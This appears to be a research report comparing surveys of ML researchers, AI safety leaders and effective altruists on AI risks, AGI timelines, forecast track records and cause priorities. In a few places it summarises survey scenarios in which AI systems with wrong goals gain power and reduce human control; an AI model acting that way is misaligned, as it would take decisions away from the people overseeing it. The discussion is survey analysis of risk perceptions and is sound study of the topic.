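Respondents often didn't make clear what they meant by misuse. Karanam, the survey's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few described a specific use, and that subjective judgement shaped the categories. One answer in the "misuse" category was about a powerful tool in the wrong hands, but it could equally have gone under "malicious use". A respondent who wrote about bad actors might have meant email scams or an engineered pandemic.

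The second of those would also worry safety researchers, and attendees at the 2026 Summit wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to take over. Other respondents rejected the safety field's view of the dangers. One, whose answer the team labelled as malicious use, worried only about people deploying much stupider AI for their own benefit, not about a rogue superintelligence.

Worries also varied with whether respondents thought AGI was inevitable. About half (51%) agreed that AGI, which the survey did not define, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the top worry for only 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who did not. Hype was the top worry for 2% and 10%, respectively.

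### What they choose from a list

Misinformation accounts for 9% of the written answers, but 77% of respondents ticked it when the UCL team showed them a list of possible harms and let them tick several (Tech Brew, 2025). Privacy makes up only 4% of the written answers, but 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent. On the same list, 59% ticked cybercrime and 47% ticked reduced social interaction.

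The written question records only the worry that comes to mind first, so a worry that nearly everyone shares can score very low if most people have a bigger one. A list can overstate worries, because ticking another box is easy and people may tick a harm they would never have thought of themselves. The UCL team took its list from a survey of the British public so that it could compare its respondents with the public, and both groups ranked misinformation, data use and cybercrime as the top three.

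ESPAI also used a list, but asked for the strength of each concern. AI Impacts showed 1,345 of its respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The scenarios that the most people thought deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern were:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
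| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Two of the other scenarios were close to the safety field's central fear. In one, a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. In the other, AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in making decisions. Grace and colleagues ranked these seventh and tenth of the eleven scenarios by level of concern, but for each scenario, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

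Grace and colleagues point out that "concern" could reflect how likely a scenario is, how bad it would be, or both. The wording of the scenarios added to this ambiguity. The misinformation scenario described something already happening, since deepfakes were circulating in October 2023, while the scenario about badly set goals described a catastrophe that might never occur. A respondent could think the catastrophe far worse and still rate misinformation higher because it was certain.

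These ratings are now old, and AI Impacts has since released results from its 2024 wave. The subtitle of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

A more recent study of a different group of experts found a different order. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which a panel usually gives its judgements over several rounds. Each of its 272 international experts chose the three risks, out of 24, that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (27%), followed by the centralisation of power (24%), then disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous AI capabilities (22% each). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, about half the share that the top risk received.

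In the same study, experts' top concerns did not always match their severity ratings. The risk of people relying too much on AI or using it unsafely ranked eighth among their top concerns but twentieth for severity. This may be because the experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, but could choose any of the 24 risks as a top concern. People may also worry about harms they see often, even when they don't consider them the worst.

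### Worried and optimistic at once

Most ML researchers are positive about AI overall. In the UCL survey, 54% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues combine the first two groups when they report that 87% believe the benefits at least balance the risks. In a 2023 survey of the British public, 57% believed this and 28% thought the risks were greater.

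Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) looked at perceived risks and benefits separately, to distinguish people who expect little of either from people who expect a lot of both. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, the largest group, with 41% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public.

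ESPAI respondents gave similarly mixed forecasts. About two-thirds thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of them still gave an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. So a researcher who says that AI's benefits outweigh its risks may still see a serious chance of disaster.

### How 3% and 5% fit together

Suppose every ML researcher is sure that AI will spread misinformation at the next few elections and thinks there is a 5% chance that it will eventually cause human extinction. The UCL team, which asked for one worry, would find that everyone named misinformation and no one named existential risk. AI Impacts, which asked for the probability of extinction, would find a median of 5%.

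The reverse is possible too. If three researchers in a hundred thought extinction 90% likely and the rest thought it impossible, the UCL figure could be 3% while ESPAI's median would be 0%. The UCL figure is a share of people and ESPAI's is a typical person's estimate of a probability, so neither can be calculated from the other.

Many ESPAI respondents must take both misinformation and extinction seriously. In the survey, 86% of those who rated the scenarios thought misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, and at least half of all respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more. AI Impacts chose at random who rated the scenarios, so the raters' extinction estimates should be typical of the whole sample. At least 36% of respondents must then hold both views, since 86% and 50% add up to 136%.

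Safety researchers might reply that someone who believes in a 5% chance of extinction ought to worry about it more. About eight billion people are alive, so a 5% chance of killing everyone amounts to 400 million deaths on average, not counting future generations. That person could answer that the 5% is little more than a guess, that misinformation is doing harm now, and that there are known ways to reduce that harm.

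So part of the gap between safety researchers and their ML colleagues may come from how much weight each group gives to unlikely but enormous harms. The surveys cannot show how much of the gap this explains. No known survey has asked safety researchers or EAs the UCL question or asked them about ESPAI's list of scenarios. Surveys of EAs usually treat AI risk as a single cause, so they do not show which dangers from AI respondents have in mind.

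### Should surveys ask about extinction at all?

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL think ESPAI undermines its own value by asking for probabilities. They argue that this treats AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. It also leaves respondents no room to say that some other kind of harm matters more. The UCL team preferred to let people describe their worries in their own words.

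Some ESPAI questions required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the survey, told Scientific American that almost any answers to these questions could support alarming conclusions. A median of 1%, for example, would still have allowed headlines about a one-in-a-hundred chance of human extinction. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and wanted funding for research that would assess each risk properly.

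Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He objected that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI could do or when it would exist, and said that such vague ideas draw attention away from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised AI Impacts for leaving the main AI ethics conferences out of its choice of venues. Researchers who publish at those conferences might well have ranked the dangers differently.

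The critics have good reason to say that a number can look better founded than it is. People who have barely thought about the subject can still give a percentage, and collecting thousands of guesses does not make their median well founded. AI Impacts accepts that experts' predictions are often inconsistent and should be treated as rough estimates.

AI Impacts gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. That would be reassuring if true, and the simplest way to check is to ask. Second, governments must guess about the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology or rush it, and AI Impacts would rather they used the stated guesses of informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. Katja Grace told Scientific American that extinction need not crowd out other subjects, but that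 at least one survey should ask about it.

There is a good case for asking people how likely a specific outcome is when that outcome is rare and grave. If an aviation regulator asked pilots only for their biggest worry, it might hear a lot about tiredness and bad weather, but it would still want to know how likely they thought a wing was to break off.

Some of the specific objections don't apply to the headline figures. AI Impacts did not tell respondents to assume HLMI in the three questions about extinction, so a sceptic could answer 0%. Respondents gave slightly higher probabilities when the question named loss of control as the cause, so leaving out the cause in the other two versions does not seem to have inflated the answers. It is harder to say whether mentioning extinction itself raises estimates. About half of the respondents, chosen at random, rated the everyday scenarios first,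 so one way to find out would be to compare their extinction estimates with everyone else's.

The UCL question is also slanted, because it sets no time frame and many people asked about "AI" in mid-2024 would have thought of the chatbots they were using. It also covers only each person's greatest worry. Karanam answers the question in the article's title with "Our survey suggests not", which goes too far, since someone who worries most about misuse may also worry about extinction. Karanam adds, however, that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

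O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that are already of clear concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". A ranking of worries cannot establish that on its own, because the right priority also depends on how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and what anyone could do about it. For the same reason, ESPAI's median does not show that preventing extinction should come before tackling misinformation. Testing Van Erven's claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms would require studying how journalists, funders and governments responded to such talk, which neither survey attempted.

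## How soon does each group expect human-level AI, and whose forecasts have held up?

AI safety leaders expect human-level AI about fifteen years sooner than other experts. In the survey for the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of AI that can do over 90% of jobs by 2033. About two months later, LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms professionals at non-physical work. In 2023, ESPAI's ML authors gave 2047 for machines that can do every task. AI has since advanced faster than most published forecasts predicted, above all in mathematics, which is evidence against the later dates. But the best-known forecast from within the safety field predicted faster progress than has occurred, and nobody has scored safety researchers' forecasts as a group.

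### ML researchers

AI Impacts has asked ML authors when machines will be able to do every task (HLMI) and when they will be able to do every occupation. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in the first three waves of the survey:

| Wave | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
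| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for machines that can do every task (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the roughly fifteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts surveyed researchers from six venues in 2023 instead of two, but respondents from the new venues gave similar answers to the others, so the wider sample doesn't explain the jump. The wording of the question doesn't explain it either. Even the 2023 respondents who got the version of the question that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

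The gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations is too large and too consistent to be chance. Question order, one of the differences that Grace and colleagues point out, may partly explain it. Just before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asked respondents to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, and to say when machines would be able to do it. A respondent who had just chosen "diplomat" and written 2120 would contradict that answer by writing 2050 for all occupations. Respondents asked about "every task" had no such example in mind and may have pictured ordinary tasks. Respondents may also think of a job as more than the tasks that make it up.

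The dates also depend on how analysts process the survey answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both require judgement. These choices probably matter more for the later date, 2116, which was 93 years away. When AI Impacts asked about fixed years, the last was usually 50 years away, so for many respondents the later date relies on extending a curve far beyond their answers.

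AI Impacts also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Someone who thinks speech recognition covered a third of the distance in their ten years of working on it would expect it to need another twenty years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, or about 2042. This assumes that progress does not speed up, although 60% of respondents said it had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said the first half.

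The 2047 date may no longer reflect what ML authors think, since AI Impacts presented its 2024 results as showing advanced AI "sooner than we thought".

In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). Voss cites diminishing returns from better hardware and from high-quality training data.

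A researcher could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI by 2033, if they thought someone would soon find a better method, so that result is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Its meaning also depends on what respondents counted as a current approach. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, identified four drivers of progress: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning (training by reward), letting models think for longer, and software that lets them act as agents. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that all four have kept working. An AAAI respondent who was thinking only of larger training runs might have been right to doubt them and still have expected too little from AI.

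### A mixed panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute set a demanding definition of AGI for LEAP's eighth round, in April and May 2026. A commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would also have to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

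The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and when they would agree if they did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, on that condition, a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. For someone who gives the median expert's answers, the overall chance of agreement is 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 75%). It reaches 50% around 2057.

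Requiring a majority of the panel to agree could instead make forecasts later, because panellists might argue for years about whether a system qualifies. Someone who expects agreement in 2050 may therefore expect the AI itself some years earlier. This may help explain why LEAP's experts, despite having seen more than two further years of progress, gave a later date for non-physical work than ESPAI's respondents had given for all tasks.

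LEAP's panellists have raised their expectations slightly. In both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the institute asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The panel's first results cover a nearer date, 2030. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" progress by then, with AI that writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days and outcompetes any human software engineer. *Introducing LEAP* reports the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress, but the institute's original wording was about what the panel would choose.

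### Safety researchers and effective altruists

The Summit's organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, doing each job better and more cheaply than people. The median date was 2030 for a 25% chance of AGI and 2033 for a 50% chance. The middle half of the dates for a 50% chance fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045, five years before the median date from LEAP's experts.

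Several attendees said that including physical jobs had pushed their dates back. One expected robots to be the last obstacle, and would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work but is stricter in other ways, since the system must beat highly skilled people in every desk-based occupation. These differences could explain some of the 17-year gap between the medians, but are unlikely to explain most of it, because AI that could do over 90% of all jobs better and more cheaply than people would already be doing most desk work very well.

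The Summit answers also varied much less than ESPAI's, and readers disagreed about why. One credited the change from "all" jobs to "over 90%", which meant respondents didn't have to guess about the hardest few. Another thought the main reason was that the surveys reached different people. Both probably contributed. Answers to the question about every occupation show how much later a forecast can be when it includes the last few jobs, and people who expect AGI soon were more likely to be in the Summit's sample.

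Ordinary alignment researchers may be less sure that AGI is close than their reputation suggests. In AE Studio's survey in early 2024, most did not expect AGI within five years but thought that their colleagues generally did. They misjudged one another's views on superintelligent AI in the same way. The Summit results from two years later also suggest that few expect AGI very soon, since only 22% of respondents gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, while 73% did so for 2035.

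No known survey has measured when a representative sample of EAs expects AGI. AE Studio put its questions about timing to the alignment researchers, and the Summit's attendees were leaders in work on existential risk. LEAP's panel includes people with EA ties, but the institute's summary of the eighth round does not give their answers separately.

| Survey and group | Date of survey | What AI must be able to do | Median or combined date for a 50% chance |
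|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, ML authors | October 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| ESPAI, ML authors | October 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP, mixed experts | April to May 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, at a high professional standard | 2050, if the panel agrees before 2100 |
| LEAP, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | As above | 2047, on the same condition |
| Summit, safety leaders | February 2026 | Over 90% of jobs, physical ones included | 2033 |
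| AE Studio, alignment researchers | Early 2024 | AGI | No date; most did not expect it within five years |
| EAs | | | No suitable survey |

### AI has outrun most forecasts

The most careful test of forecasts so far comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the organisers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). On four measures of AI progress, these are the probabilities that participants had given to what actually happened:

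| Measure of AI progress | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, because these also covered subjects such as energy and weapons. Experts were further off on some of the climate questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air,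 experts by more.

These results suggest that the experts' better record on AI could reflect a tendency to expect fast progress in their own subject rather than better judgment. That tendency would make their forecasts more accurate only when progress speeds up. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

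ESPAI's largest known error is in mathematics. According to Todd, the median estimate in the 2024 wave was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

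LEAP's panellists disagreed widely about the same question in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. Most of them were therefore right that it was fairly likely to happen eventually, but forecasts for 2040 don't show whether anyone expected it as soon as 2026.

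ML researchers surveyed in 2016 may have been too optimistic about many tasks. Grace and colleagues compared the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about since 2016, and found that by 2023 the forecast date had moved later for 15 of them. But AI Impacts kept tasks on the list even if AI could already do them, so respondents may also have been slow to notice some achievements. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years, but they badly misjudged how soon AI would do original mathematics.

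Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming. In November and December 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the round closed. One reader noted that the model had solved five of only 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The median forecast was still about five years too late, but ability improved less than the scores suggest.

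AI also progressed faster than LEAP's panellists expected on longer software tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The best result was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth round opened on 20 April 2026. Panellists forecast the best result by the end of the year, with medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's median almost eight months before the end of the year and was 18 minutes short of the experts' median.

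The same experts gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of 2026, and in October he thought this was on track. If he is right, the length would need to grow by only another third to reach eight hours, and the experts' date would look much too late.

It is less clear what eight-hour tasks would mean for AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used METR's measure to predict when an AI company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. They concluded that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what task length marks that point, or whether any finite length does, and people disagree sharply about whether the growth in task length will keep speeding up. The three forecasters now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers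 at AI companies and extend that trend.

Todd's wider review of the previous 18 months found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

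This is a personal review of selected forecasts, and Todd is one of the forecasters reviewed. But it covers similar topics to the institute's scoring, and its findings are mostly the same. It also includes some forecasts that were not too low. Todd expected the leading AI companies to earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, which may prove too high, and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

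### Have safety researchers forecast any better?

None of these exercises scored safety researchers separately. The tournament's organisers compared experts with superforecasters, LEAP's headline figures combine several professions, and Todd's "AI experts" are not a sample of safety researchers. Two narrower records come closer to a separate score for safety researchers.

The first is the research group Epoch AI's review of 421 people's forecasts for 2025. The forecasters came mainly through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which explains AI trends. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. These views are common in the safety field, but Epoch AI did not establish how many of the forecasters worked in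 it.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
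| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on two of the five technical tests, too low on two and too high on one. They did better than the experts and superforecasters in the tournament, but their task was easier. They were forecasting one year ahead instead of three, and they started after a sharp rise in AI's abilities was already visible. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% by around the time they answered.

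They were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the questionnaire gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Even from the correct figure, the threefold growth that the more bullish of them assumed would have given only $19.2 billion. They also greatly overestimated public concern about technology.

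The second record belongs to the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts advanced AI and its dangers. Its *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario against events and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change predicted to take six months would take about nine. They had greatly overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%.

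Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts even though it predicted progress that was too fast, because most other forecasts were too slow by a wider margin. The scenario also described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, which was faster than their median forecasts. Still, one prominent team doesn't represent a field in which most people in 2024 did not expect AGI within five years. People remember *AI 2027* partly because it was specific and bold, and safety researchers who made less dramatic forecasts have received less attention.

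The group's dates have also shifted. According to Voss, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, pushed their median date for AGI back from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning roughly AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. By November, everyone in the group thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

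AGI and a superhuman AI researcher are different milestones, so the move from 2034 to 2027 is smaller than it looks. The November change was a reasonable response to new evidence. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. LEAP's eighth round and the Summit survey both took place months earlier, so their respondents might also give earlier dates now.

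The AI Futures forecasters also disagree with ML researchers about how quickly AI will improve after it reaches human level. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was that superintelligence would follow about a year after AI could do all coding, and Eli Lifland's was about two years. The median ESPAI respondent gave a 10% chance of AI vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty years. ESPAI respondents should if anything have expected a shorter wait than the forecasters, because HLMI covers every task and so is a later starting point. AI Impacts also asked them about the argument that AI doing its own research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct.

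### Being right about benchmarks and being right about catastrophe

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the tournament's experts did, and also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Their errors about progress don't necessarily mean that they underestimated the danger too. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk, it found almost no correlation.

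This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because participants differed little in accuracy, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The accuracy scores also seem to have combined questions about AI with questions about energy and weapons, so they could have hidden a tendency for people who did well on the AI questions to worry more about AI.

Epoch AI also found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 made bolder forecasts for 2025 than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. One reason is that people who agree about test scores can disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, have very different timelines largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing everything people can do.

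Researchers who agree about when powerful AI will arrive can still disagree about whether it will lead to catastrophe. Two researchers might both expect AI to run its own research by 2028, but only one of them might expect people to keep control of it. Their disagreement is about whether alignment methods will work, how companies and governments will respond, and whether AI systems will try to gain power. A score of 94% on FrontierMath provides very little evidence on any of these questions.

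LEAP's median expert thought a catastrophe by 2100 much more likely if progress is rapid, but even then put the chance at no more than 10%.

Epoch AI's review includes a few forecasts about dangerous abilities, which bear more directly on catastrophe than test scores do. AI Digest asked people how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of the risks from its models during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give people without expert training much help in making such weapons.

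A common way to score such forecasts is to average the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 100%. Lower scores are better. These three forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but these results are no evidence that a worried and well-informed group could foresee which dangerous abilities would arrive within a year.

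Estimates of the risk of catastrophe will be very hard to test. Suppose one person puts the risk by 2100 at 25% and another at 5%, and both spread it evenly over the years. The first would give a 98.6% chance of avoiding catastrophe over the next four years and the second 99.7%, so four safe years would hardly favour one estimate over the other. If the first person thinks most of the danger comes soon after AGI, as many safety researchers do, a safe decade after AGI would be much stronger evidence against their view.

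The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did much to popularise worries about superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

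## Do effective altruists share alignment researchers' priorities and outlook?

Some effective altruists (EAs) share alignment researchers' focus on AI, but many do not. In the latest large survey of the movement, about a third of EAs called AI risk a top priority, and nearly as many said the same of global health and poverty. The EAs most involved in the movement lean further towards AI. In AE Studio's smaller survey, AI risk ranked behind both global health and animal welfare, which started an argument about EAs' actual views. No known survey has asked alignment researchers to rank the same causes, though most presumably prioritize AI risk, since they chose to work on it.

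### AE Studio's ranking of causes

In early 2024 AE Studio asked about 250 EAs how promising they found each of the movement's main causes. They gave the highest ratings to global health and development, the welfare of farmed and wild animals, and work on how to choose causes and give effectively. They rated AI risk and existential risk in general lower.

AE Studio also asked the EAs it surveyed to predict the views of EAs as a whole, and they expected AI risk and existential risk to rank highest. On average, respondents rated AI risk 3.84 out of 5, close to the score of 4 that meant "somewhat promising", but predicted that EAs as a whole would rate it 4.43.

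Respondents were less enthusiastic about longtermist causes as a group. About 25% agreed that these causes should be effective altruism's primary focus, and about 45% disagreed. About 30% viewed the movement's shift towards them positively, and 35% did not. Respondents had predicted that more than 40% of effective altruists would agree with each view.

AE Studio suspected that EAs judge the movement's priorities by where the money goes, since large funders such as Open Philanthropy give existential risk more weight than ordinary members do. That is plausible, but survey figures from the research group Rethink Priorities don't fit it well. A few weeks before AE Studio's survey, about 600 EAs told the group how they would divide the movement's resources. They wanted more for AI and less for global health than an estimate of actual spending in 2019 showed. But the estimate was almost five years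 old, and funders may have moved towards AI by then.

EAs also misjudged one another's views on which single quality makes a person most effective. They overestimated the share of EAs who would choose high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much others valued a strong work ethic, collaboration and people skills. Alignment researchers made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

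### Rethink Priorities' objection

David Moss, who leads survey work at Rethink Priorities, called AE Studio's conclusion about causes overstated. His organisation runs the EA Survey, which is much larger than AE Studio's. In the 2020 wave, respondents rated global poverty slightly above AI risk, and animal welfare well below both. Moss and Schmiess's write-up of that wave found that respondents who said they were more engaged supported longtermist causes more. Moss therefore thought "lukewarm" was the wrong description. On this account, the movement contains a more engaged group that favours longtermist causes and a less engaged group that favours helping people now.

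Cameron Berg of AE Studio replied that the two surveys had reached different people. AE Studio had looked for EAs who spent more than five hours a week on a cause. The EA Survey also included people still choosing a career and people who take well-paid jobs in order to donate. Berg argued that AE Studio's respondents were nearly all highly engaged, so their answers were evidence against Moss's account of what highly engaged EAs believe.

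Moss then looked only at the most involved respondents in the EA Survey. More than 500 worked for EA organisations, and about 800 worked directly on a cause. Both groups prioritised AI risk and biosecurity (preventing pandemics, including engineered ones) over global poverty and animal welfare. Each group was at least twice the size of AE Studio's whole EA sample, so Berg's explanation doesn't work.

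In Rethink Priorities' 2022 survey of about 3,000 people, highly engaged EAs were much more likely than less engaged ones to favor longtermist causes. Among the highly engaged, 47% gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, and 13% only to a near-term cause such as global poverty or mental health. Among the less engaged, the figures were 26% and 31%.

Berg pointed out that Rethink Priorities had itself found EAs complaining about too much attention to AI and too little to animals and global health. Moss answered that these complaints came from people dissatisfied with the movement, 16% of whom mentioned the focus on AI and other existential risks. The evidence about neglected causes came from only 38 people, eight of whom mentioned animals and four global poverty. Berg and Moss agreed that at least a significant minority of EAs think the movement has moved too far towards AI.

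Two surveys leave it unclear whether effective altruists (EAs) are lukewarm about longtermism or divided over it. In the 2022 EA Survey, 46% agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. Answers formed two peaks, one on each side of neutral. In AE Studio's survey, answers about the shift towards longtermist causes formed a single peak close to neutral, so Berg resisted the word "divided".

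Both results could be right, because the questions differ. An EA might personally put AI first and still be neutral about the movement's shift, or might object to the movement having any "primary focus". Berg still defended AE Studio's findings, but conceded that Rethink Priorities' results were a better guide to action because Rethink Priorities had a larger sample and asked more precise questions about resources.

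### Why the two surveys disagree

AE Studio asked respondents how "promising" each cause was, while the EA Survey asks how much of the movement's resources each should get, on a scale from none to "top priority". Respondents can easily call every cause very promising. Moss suggested they might also use the word for a young cause with room to grow. That could have raised the rating for animal welfare, which is a fairly small field, but it can't explain the high rating for global health, one of the movement's oldest and largest causes.

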